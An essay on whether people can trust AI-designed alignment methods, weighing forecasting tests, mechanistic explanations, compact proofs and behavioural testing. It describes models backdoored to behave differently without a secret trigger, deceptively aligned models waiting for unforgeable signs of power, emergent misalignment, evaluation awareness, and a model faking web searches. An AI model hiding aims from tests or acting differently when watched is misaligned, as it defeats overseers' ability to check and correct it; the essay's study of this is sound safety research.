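A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Under the proposal, a government would supply a varied set of prompts, and the developers would have to predict these probabilities without running the model. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", they might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". Their average error would have to stay below a fixed limit. They could use other AI systems for help only if they could predict those systems equally well.

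The author accepted that this test might stop anyone from training new frontier models for a long time, and thought that would be good. The test might also be impossible to pass. The author guessed that developers could not pass it even for a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters without serious effort, and the small models in Anthropic's August 2026 study had at least 300 times as many parameters. But the author thought the test would be far too easy if developers had to predict only the general approach a model would take to a programming task.

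Other researchers quickly found ways to cheat the rule. A developer could train a model to behave stupidly unless the prompt began with a secret string of characters. The government wouldn't know the string, so the developer would only have to predict the stupid behaviour. Volkswagen did something similar with cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Someone also pointed out that, read literally, the rule would allow a harmful model as long as its developers correctly predicted the harm.

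The author first presented the test as sufficient for releasing a powerful model, but dropped that claim within the month and kept the test as one check among several. In March 2024 the author stopped endorsing the proposal because they no longer believed in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training so it could pursue other goals later.

People don't need to predict every token an AI-designed method will lead a model to produce. A company that wants to rely on the flattery cure, for example, mainly has to know when its model will flatter. But the loophole with the secret string applies to these easier forecasts too. If an AI agent designs a method that works wherever people are likely to look, they will forecast its behaviour very accurately in those places, even if it fails elsewhere.

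### Scoring explanations by the predictions they improve

Forecasts can also test an explanation. If an explanation captures why a model behaves as it does, someone who has read it should predict the model's behavior better than someone who hasn't.

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea. They used templates with interchangeable phrases to write yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as power seeking and sycophancy. They put the questions to two small open models and recorded how likely each was to answer yes. GPT-4 then had to predict those probabilities for new questions, some with phrases that had not appeared before. They gave it ten similar questions with the model's answers, either alone or with an explanation of each answer.

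The researchers tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model had answered differently, the model's own step-by-step reasoning, and two different lists of the words that seemed to have influenced the model most. None reliably helped. On a measure of error where 0 is perfect, GPT-4 averaged 0.10 for the first model without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the second model, it averaged 0.08 without them and 0.08 to 0.10 with them.

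Mills and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was simply bad at using explanations. They replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula, so that they could write explanations they knew to be true. GPT-4 was able to use these explanations. A vague description of the formula cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people who each spent 40 hours on a sample of the original questions also got no clear benefit from the explanations overall, although some kinds helped them with questions about hiring.

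Newer models explain their answers better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

The explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy. A model's explanation of its own answer helped more than one written by another model, even a stronger one. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car run over four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

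Tools that look inside a model have done less well on this kind of test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent find odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to identify the cause. Google's Gemma model, for example, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misdescribed the output in only 1 of 30. Other AI agents had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity gave them no advantage over reading the conversation.

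The same kinds of tool had helped researchers find behaviour they had deliberately trained into models, so the tools pick up real information. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the thing the agent had edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs included a causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered.

Developers can learn from these experiments to check how an explanation affects forecasts before giving it any weight. But the experiments all concern how one finished model responds to a changed prompt. Predicting what a training method will do to a different model is probably harder, because training changes the model itself.

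### How well experts and AI systems forecast

The best-known surprise in recent alignment research is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Owain Evans, director of the nonprofit TruthfulAI, described the discovery in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. His team trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them to the user. The model then gave malicious advice and sometimes praised the Nazis. In what Evans calls "a little survey", the team asked people to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising. The respondents did not expect it, and Evans knows of no theory that had predicted it.

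This is weaker evidence of poor foresight than it may seem, because the survey was small and the team asked about a result they already found surprising. People who failed to predict that result might still predict ordinary ones well.

Evans's work on repairs is more worrying for anyone who hopes to predict where a method will fail. One apparent remedy is to dilute the bad data with good data. In one experiment, the team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. When someone asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships. A forecaster could have predicted that dilution would leave some misalignment behind without thinking to test the model on maritime questions.

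Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared forecasters more systematically in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They recruited 25 experts in language processing to predict which research ideas would succeed, and built an AI system for the same task from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 and a tool for finding relevant papers. The system was right 64.4% of the time and beat the experts by a large margin. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI agent. The ideas were for improving AI systems in general, so the study doesn't directly measure how well anyone foresees failures of safety training.

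In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to that. They asked whether training a given model on a given dataset would make a particular kind of misbehaviour clearly more common. They trained 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. To make the test realistic, they built their forecasting system from results on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, trained on datasets not used to build the system.

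Leading AI models did badly when asked directly to forecast whether a misbehaviour would increase. They scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. A more structured system scored 0.80. In it, an AI agent reads through the dataset and reports anything likely to corrupt a model, and a second step scores how strongly the data pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with how often that misbehaviour usually emerges and how often the model already shows it.

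The structured system had a Brier score of 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would have scored about 0.17. The system did better than that, but much worse than the second forecaster in the invented example. When Chen and colleagues gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol and let it combine them, it ranked the cases almost as well, at 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

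The system could be useful for AI-designed methods, since many of them consist largely of new training data, and a warning before training takes less work than an audit afterwards. But the researchers tested it only on datasets of about 1,000 examples, one form of training, and misbehaviour they had named in advance. They also used its output to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset. This often reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear when they audited one of the models in open-ended conversations.

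The forecasters in this comparison were all AI systems or statistical rules. If people rely on a method because such a system predicts that it is safe, they are trusting the system's track record. That may be reasonable for the kinds of dataset on which it has a record, but it doesn't mean that people could predict where the method will fail themselves. They would have little warning if a new kind of method fell outside what the system had learned.

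### Failures that nobody can stage

Every forecast described so far concerns behaviour that somebody could later check. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objects that the most important behaviour cannot be checked. A model might cooperate with people until it had enough power to act against them. Whether it will do so is a question about generalisation, which prediction evaluations are meant to test. But people who are good at predicting what models do in tests may still not be good at predicting whether a model will turn against them.

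An extreme case is a model that behaves well unless it sees the two factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has factored. The model could recognise the factors by multiplying them together, but testers can't produce them, so they can't test how it would respond. The factors stand in for any sign of real power that people can't convincingly fake. Forecasters could correctly predict the model's behaviour on every other prompt without learning how it behaves when it sees the factors.

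Hubinger also argues that people can forecast well without the kind of understanding that matters. They could study ordinary web text until they were good at guessing how a model would continue it, or train a similar model and see what it did. If a superintelligent system were hiding its aims by imitating web text perfectly, someone who assumed it would always do so would predict it very well until it stopped.

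The ban's proposer doubted that the dangerous models the test would miss were realistic. Hubinger answered that nobody had a strong reason to believe they were unrealistic, and that without one, passing the test couldn't be enough to label a model safe. The proposer came to agree. The proposer also argued that very precise predictions would eventually require people to model what happens inside the system. Developers could also have to predict what the model would do after someone altered its internal activity, where knowing about web text wouldn't help much. Hubinger flatly rejected the claim that precise prediction requires such understanding, and the two did not settle that point.

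Defenders of this view can best reply by conceding that good forecasts are not sufficient and arguing only that they are necessary. Suppose that people who understand a method pass a prediction evaluation nine times in ten, and that people who don't understand it still pass six times in ten because they recognize familiar patterns. If the two groups are equally common, a pass raises the chance that someone understands the method only from 50% to 60%, while a fail lowers it to 20%. If developers can't say where a method will fail in settings they could test, everyone has good reason not to trust them about settings they can't test.

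Researchers can also make a pass more informative by choosing forecasts about cases very different from those used to build the forecaster. Chen and colleagues partly did this by forecasting strong models from weak ones, and they suggest going further by withholding whole kinds of misbehaviour while building the forecaster. Evidence from inside the model might also help. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes methods that identify the internal features behind a model's correct answers in familiar conditions, then use those features to predict whether it will be right in unfamiliar ones. If people can do this reliably, they have some basis for forecasting what happens in situations they can't stage, because they can ask whether the same mechanism would still be at work there.

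None of this helps predict the failure of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, because the mechanism responsible might never have been active while anyone was observing the model. How serious that is depends on what people want the method for. When a company releases a chat model, most untested conversations will resemble tested ones, and the company can usually fix failures it didn't foresee. When it uses a method to align a successor that will take over safety research, the situation it most needs to forecast may never have occurred. Hubinger would therefore have evaluators examine why developers think they understand their model, which brings back the demand for an explanation.

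## The view that people must be able to explain why it works

The most demanding view is that people may rely on a method only if they can correctly explain why it works. This view is attractive because an explanation can apply to situations that nobody has tested or could stage. A researcher who knows that the fix for flattery works by making honest answers more frequent has some reason to expect honesty in conversations unlike any of the tests. Her reason is much weaker if she knows only that the fix has passed every test so far.

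The people who have argued for similar views wrote about understanding AI models, or about handing alignment research over to AI systems in general. It is an inference that their arguments also apply to particular methods designed by AI.

### Examining the developer

In 2023 Hubinger proposed that evaluators examine developers as well as models. Developers would have to show that they understood what sort of model their training had produced, and why it had produced that model rather than another. He was responding to the growing use of behavioural tests, like those OpenAI described when it released GPT-4. He thought such tests were good for finding out what a model can do but poor for finding out whether it is aligned.

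His reason is that a model can hide bad aims more easily than it can hide skills. If evaluators suspect that a model is concealing a skill, they can fine-tune it on tasks that need the skill, and the training will push it to perform. But a model that merely pretends to share its developers' aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so more training has nothing to correct. Anyone trying to expose it by testing also has to contend with a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger thinks it may be easier to find training methods that never produce such a model than to catch one afterwards. He also worried that if passing behavioural tests were accepted as showing that a model was safe, developers would have little reason to do more.

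He wanted to keep behavioural tests, which might catch the first deceptive model and let researchers study it. He also wanted to add a requirement for understanding that would become stricter as models became more capable.

Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how a developer could prove that it understood its model. As one possibility, he suggested testing whether the developer could remove a fault by taking something out of the original training data. Developers usually fix a fault by adding training, as in the invented cure for flattery, and the addition may work for reasons they haven't guessed. Taking data out to remove the fault would be harder, and a developer that could do so would probably have found the cause. Hubinger accepted that retraining a leading model for this purpose would cost too much. The test would be affordable for many AI-designed methods, though, because agents develop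 them on small models. An examiner could ask people which training examples make the method work, remove those, and train again.

### Three routes to confidence

Another alignment researcher asked readers to imagine that they are about to launch an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In this scenario, they are at least 50% confident that its actions will end the period of greatest danger from AI. The researcher sorted the possible justifications for that confidence into three kinds and doubted all of them.

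| Source of confidence | Why the researcher doubts it | Counterpart for an AI-designed method |
|---|---|---|
| People have read the system's plan and found it good | The plan may be too complex to check, or may leave the important choices until later | Reading the method's code and description |
| People understand how the system thinks | Developers train these systems instead of building them, and know little about their thinking | Explaining what the training changes in the model |
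| The system has done many similar tasks well | The decisive task has no safe rehearsal, and a capable system may recognise a rehearsal | Held-out tests and the record of earlier methods |

Suppose the plan is a long string of code, and people work out that it describes strands of DNA for building a tiny factory. They would struggle to confirm that the plan does nothing else. Or suppose the plan is to set up a laboratory, run experiments and decide what to do next from the results. To approve that, people have to trust the system's judgement, so they again need to understand how it thinks. The researcher was least pessimistic about understanding the system's thinking.

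Much of this pessimism depends on the assumption, which the researcher acknowledged, that an early AGI could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If progress is smoother, as many others in the field expect, precedent becomes more useful because people can learn from failures they survive.

Reading the AI's output is also more promising for an alignment method than for a plan to build a DNA factory, because a method can be short. EM posterior, for example, takes a few paragraphs to describe. But someone who has read every line of a training procedure still doesn't know what model it will produce. To know that, she needs either precedent or an explanation of why the procedure works.

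Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for many years, makes the general case for understanding in *Understandability principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website about alignment. The entry states that the more people understand of what goes on inside their AI, the more likely they are to succeed in aligning it. It concedes that this is so broad that it may verge on an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval without committing anybody to much. Yudkowsky's *Effability principle*, which is more specific and more controversial, concerns insight into the deep structure of an AI system's thinking. His example is expected utility, an idea that lets people separate what a system wants from what it believes will happen, which they might not otherwise think to do.

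Neither principle sets a minimum, but Yudkowsky sets one in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that he no longer cares how a method works, provided that people have "justifiable cause" to believe the resulting AGI will not kill everyone. By that standard, people need an explanation only if nothing else could justify the belief.

### The client who wanted seven red lines

John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, and the client takes this to mean that it is possible in principle. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that people who hand alignment research to an AI will be in the client's position. He expects their own ignorance to be the main obstacle,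 however good the AI is.

In his example, someone asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. The model answers by predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for looking inside the model confirms that this is all it is doing. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so he trusts the answer.

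The colleague's explanation is correct, but the boss goes wrong because he hasn't noticed that a prediction of internet text has no bearing on whether the action is a good idea. So even a true explanation can mislead people who don't understand the problem well enough to see what the explanation implies.

A client who can't tell that the work is bad can't improve it by trial and error. She also can't easily hire someone to judge it, since it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth thinks better software design could prevent some mistakes, but only if the designer knows which mistakes to expect. He mainly advises people who hope to outsource alignment to learn more about it, especially about aligning systems much smarter than people. He doesn't expect anyone to understand it fully in time, but he thinks partial understanding helps, because a boss who had thought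 about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the error.

Wentworth demands that the client understand the problem, which is different from demanding an explanation of the method. The manager at the invented company might know nothing about fine-tuning, but if she knows that flattery includes giving in to mistaken users, she can still ask whether the grader checks for that.

### Nobody understands a whole airliner

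In a comment on the post, Jonathan Paulson objected that the argument "proves way too much". Tim Cook could not design an iPhone by himself, and Boeing's chief executive could not design an airliner. No one person could, yet the products work because checking work is often easier than doing it. Paulson thought AI researchers could treat an idea from an AI system like a paper from another laboratory. It might be wrong or even malicious, but they would be in a good position to judge it.

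Wentworth replied that whoever is in charge should be able to do any single piece of the work, down to the level of standardised parts, though nobody has to be able to do all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs could do this at Apple, and that Boeing's planes are "probably wildly suboptimal" because nobody there can. The Boeing example concedes a lot, because a plane that burns too much fuel but always lands safely is a success for anyone whose main concern is safety. A better example for his view is his uncle, who is in the septic business and hired someone to write a simple app to track his customers. The uncle could see that the result was slow and full of bugs, but he had no way to pick out a competent developer in advance and couldn't afford to keep trying.

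The commenter DirectedEvolution proposed that outsourcing can work when a non-expert can easily check the final result. Anyone could see that the Apollo astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home. Louis XV had the money to reward whoever made a smallpox vaccine, but there was then no standard way to find out whether a medicine worked. Wentworth mostly agreed, but he rejected the further idea that people who can't check a solution could outsource the checking too. The client in the sketch would get nowhere by hiring a second expert to plan how to verify the first one's lines, and would do better to try drawing them herself.

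The airliner comparison holds for much of an AI-designed method. Many people understand the statistics behind EM posterior, for example, and a team could divide up the remaining parts as engineers do.

The comparison with airliners is weaker when people have to judge the result. An airline soon finds out whether its planes fly, but a model that behaves well in every test might be aligned or might be waiting for a chance to misbehave. The comparison also assumes that somebody understands each part. Some engineer can say what any given bracket in an airliner is for and roughly what load would break it, but nobody can say as much about most parts of a trained model. People might also lose this kind of knowledge of the methods if AI agents start to produce what Wen and colleagues call "alien science".

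Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Wentworth's argument gives no reason to prefer methods designed by people, because people who can't recognise a good solution from an AI system can't recognise their own either. Wentworth answered that those who want AI to solve alignment are usually trying to avoid the hard parts of the problem, and so understand it less. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about automating alignment research, said that this did not describe him. He wants people to work on alignment now, partly so that they can judge what AI systems produce later.

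Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, later reviewed the post and found it not charitable enough. She argued that if checking ideas were no easier than having them, someone who solved alignment could not convince anyone else. But she saw a difficulty for her own side. Developers could train an AI system to explain its answers clearly on subjects that people know well, but they would lack the expertise to tell whether its explanations were equally good on alignment.

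### Testing an explanation by swapping activity

If regulators demanded an explanation, they would need a way to tell whether it was correct or only sounded right. The most rigorous tests come from mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to work out which algorithms trained models use.

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test an explanation of a model's behaviour. As a model processes an input, each of its parts produces numbers called activations. Researchers use their explanation to work out which activations they could replace with ones from a different input without changing the model's behaviour. They then make the replacements and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

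Redwood Research tried this on a small model that judges whether a row of brackets is balanced. For example, (()) is balanced and )( is not. As a simplified case, suppose researchers believe that one part of the model checks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. That is true of both rows, so the researchers can run the model on (()) while giving that part the activations it had on )(. If they are right, the model should still answer that the row is balanced. If the answer changes, the part must be doing something else as well.

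Researchers usually score an explanation by how much of its performance the model keeps, on average, after the replacements. This average can hide problems because the replacements may improve performance on some inputs and offset the damage they do on others. Scoring each input separately mostly solves this.

Hubinger's complaint is harder to answer. Suppose someone explains a model by claiming every part of it matters for everything it does. Causal scrubbing then has nothing to replace, so the model's behaviour stays the same and the explanation gets a perfect score. The test can show that an explanation includes enough, but not that everything in it is needed. A reply to Hubinger reported that Redwood had begun using an automated search for explanations, which partly dealt with the problem.

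### Better explanations make shorter proofs

A test that the trivial explanation cannot pass has to reward people for what their explanation allows them to skip. Arithmetic has simple examples. Suppose someone claims that n² + n is even for every whole number up to a million. They could work out a million cases, or they could notice that

$$n^2 + n = n(n+1)$$

One of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the product is too. Whoever sees this can replace a million calculations with one line.

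Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied the same idea to neural networks. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is but requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a minimum accuracy for a model with much less computation.

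The researchers found that each model pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers used facts like these to reduce the number of cases they had to check. For example, they proved that a model must be right on an input with four different numbers if it is right on certain simpler inputs made from the same numbers. Where they couldn't explain a component, they had to assume in the proof that it did as much harm as it could.

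| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The model's overall structure, to check only simple inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| How the model attends to and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for which components barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

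The last two proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses more understanding guarantees twice the accuracy. Across the 102 types of proof the researchers tried, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. For a given type of proof, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that matched the explanation more closely.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used such proofs to compare explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so there are 14,400 pairs to try. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of how such networks work, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. A proof based on one of them guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for every network. Their own explanation, which unified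 the other two, gave a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds to check, compared with 2.2 seconds to try every pair.

For about half of the networks, their own proof guaranteed nothing either. When they examined these networks, they found that many worked differently from their explanation, which they had not realised until the proofs failed. They also ran an earlier paper's experiments, which altered parts of a network, on a network that they knew the earlier paper's explanation could not fit. These results, by contrast, supported the same conclusion as before.

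However, a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation. The researchers may have assumed the worst where they didn't need to, and the explanation that guaranteed 0% did contain true observations about the networks.

Compact proofs could let people accept an explanation from an AI agent they didn't trust, as long as they trusted the program that checks it. Wu and colleagues designed their checking program so that it never guarantees more than a network's true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee rather than a wrong one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the approach can test any explanation of a model's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

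Some explanations found in this way are surprisingly detailed. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier work had shown what one layer of these networks computed, but only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in the layer works out the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Together the rectangles approximate this integral:

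$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, k is a frequency the network has learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b, so the correct answer scores highest. This explanation let the researchers put a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

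### Why the proofs have not reached large models

All these networks do tasks that people could program in a few lines. Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle to going further is noise. A model contains many small irregularities that have little effect in practice. But unless people know why they don't add up, a proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When the researchers simplified several components at once, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, which funded their work, hopes eventually to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains and to tell whether its outputs look good "for the right reasons".

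Another obstacle was that people had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how researchers could in principle build a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes activity across many layers of a model with one shared list of features. The paper tests this mainly on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The guarantee was meaningful for a single layer of one type, but not for the whole model.

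Somani had some success by changing the model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026). He first used automated solvers to check explanations of how small models close quotation marks and match brackets. To do something similar with a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, he had to remove some components and replace others with short programs he could check. His bracket-matching explanation was then exact only if it included all 144 of the model's attention heads. This is close to the trivial explanation that Hubinger complained about, but here it may be true, and some behaviour may have no short explanation.

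With larger models, researchers often explain a more readable stand-in for part of the model instead of the part itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how rewording a sentence affects these stand-ins. In one example, the stand-in's main features for a request about culturing a pathogen concerned pathogens. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the main features to ones about workplace culture, and a safety auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Across five families of models, changing a single word could reduce the average overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after the change to 37–79%, depending on the model and the type of stand-in.

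Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's next word changed after 21% of the small rewordings. Ladner and Althoff also retrained one of GPT-2's stand-ins, which lowered the proven upper bound on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its top 20 features could be proved to survive rewording. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly extends findings about a single input to a small range of inputs around it, but its guarantees become looser as models get wider.

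Even a complete proof about a trained model would answer only part of Hubinger's question. It could show how the model picks the largest number, but not why training produced a model that works that way. To rely on an AI-designed method for a new model, people need to know what the training will do to that model.

### Ordinary training would fail too

One objection is that the alignment training developers already use does not meet this standard. Leike's evidence that Anthropic's training almost eliminated blackmail by its models comes from tests, not from an account of what changed inside them. People who reject AI-designed methods because nobody can fully explain them would also have to reject most human-designed methods to be consistent.

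Hubinger would not see this as a reason to relax the rule. He thinks machine-learning researchers have become used to releasing powerful systems they don't understand, which would be abnormal in any other industry. That claim about other industries goes too far, as the example of lithium shows. His proposal to demand more understanding as models become more capable is a better answer. People could release today's chat models with only a modest understanding of why their training works, but require much more before using a method on a system that might be able to fool its evaluators. Somebody would still have to decide how capable a model must be before the stricter demands apply.

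People also have reason to demand more of AI-designed methods, even ones they can read easily, because agents can try far more methods than a human team can. The more methods they try, the more likely it is that the best one scored well partly because of a flaw in the tests. Held-out tests reduce this risk, but they can have the same flaw. A correct explanation would help because it is a different kind of evidence, provided that the agents haven't also been competing to write the explanations that reviewers like best.

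That proviso matters because developers who must supply an explanation will supply one whether or not anybody can check it. Until compact proofs or something like them work on large models, it would be more realistic to demand explanations that people can test by experiment. The invented company could use existing tools to train two more copies of its model and find out whether honesty or bluntness made the method work. This would cost about as much as running the method twice more, and the result would be good evidence, but not proof.

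## Whether tests can reach the failures that matter

People who accept test results and people who demand an explanation can agree completely about what a test found. They disagree about the failures it had no chance of finding. Tests can take the place of understanding if four conditions hold:

- The test cases resemble the cases in which people will use the method.
- People can repeat the trials often enough to detect rare failures.
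- People can survive a failure and correct it.
- The system behaves in the same way in a test as in use.

Drug trials roughly meet all four conditions, which is why doctors can prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. The patients in a trial resemble later patients and often number in the thousands, doctors can usually stop the drug if it does harm, and the drug acts on the body the same way whether or not anyone is recording the results. Alignment methods meet fewer of these conditions as people rely on them more heavily.

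| Condition | Using the method in an experiment | Training a public model with it | Aligning a successor that will do safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases resemble use | Yes, because the experiment is the use | Largely, if the tests come from real conversations | Not if the successor has abilities or powers that no tested model had |
| Trials can be repeated | Yes, on small models | Yes for single answers, rarely for whole training runs | Hardly, because each trial means training another successor |
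| Failures can be survived and corrected | Yes | Usually, with monitoring and a way to withdraw the model | Only while people can still detect the failure and act on it |
| Being tested makes no difference | Probably, since small models are worse at recognising tests | Doubtful for the strongest models | Nobody can assume it, since a scheming model would have a reason to behave well in tests |

Anthropic tried one of its agents' methods from April 2026 on a commercial model and saw no gain. The earlier tests on small models had not resembled production closely enough to reveal this. The mismatch led only to a disappointing experiment, but a developer that discovered one after a successor model had taken over its safety research might no longer be able to correct it.

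### What a clean record proves

Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials of a method and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. A company would be very happy if its chat model flattered users that rarely, but even one failure would be too many if it gave someone working instructions for a biological weapon. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, testers would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

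The bound also covers only the kinds of case that the testers sampled. In the invented cure for flattery, suppose that one message in 10,000 contains a poem about a dead parent, and that the model flatters every user who sends one. That makes 10,000 failures in 100 million uses. If the test set contains no such poems, testers will never see these failures, however many times they run it. A random sample of 3,000 real messages would be better, but it would have only about a one in four chance of including such a poem.

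Three thousand answers from a successor are 3,000 trials of that model but only one trial of the method that trained it. If a developer has used the method on one successor and seen no failure, the upper bound on the chance that the method produces a bad successor, at 95% confidence, is 95%. After ten good successors in a row, it is still about 26%. Even that assumes the ten are alike, when each would probably be more capable than the last. So people who rely on a method to align successors have to get most of their confidence elsewhere, such as from tests on smaller models or an explanation of why the method should carry over.

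### Tests made from real conversations

Developers can make test cases more like real use by drawing them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took conversations between people and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted several kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the counts with what happened after release.

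The forecasts were good, with a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale across three releases. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But much misbehaviour stayed about as common as before, so for GPT-5.4, guessing that nothing would change did about as well overall as the simulation.

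The worst forecast was for how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast was too low mostly because the simulation differed from the live system in technical ways.

An error of that size is tolerable for a habit like this one, which a company can fix after release, but it would not be for a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, yet 100 million real conversations would contain about ten such failures. Old conversations also can't show how a model will behave once people give it powers that earlier models lacked.

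### Models that recognise a test

Tests become misleading if a model recognises them and changes its behaviour. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

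That experiment measured what models can do when asked, but models also bring up evaluation unprompted. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did this in 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning.

Most figures from 2026 are higher, but they depend heavily on the method of measurement. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is hard to interpret, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites results from the system card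 for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published document on the model's safety. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, the signs of awareness were linked to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

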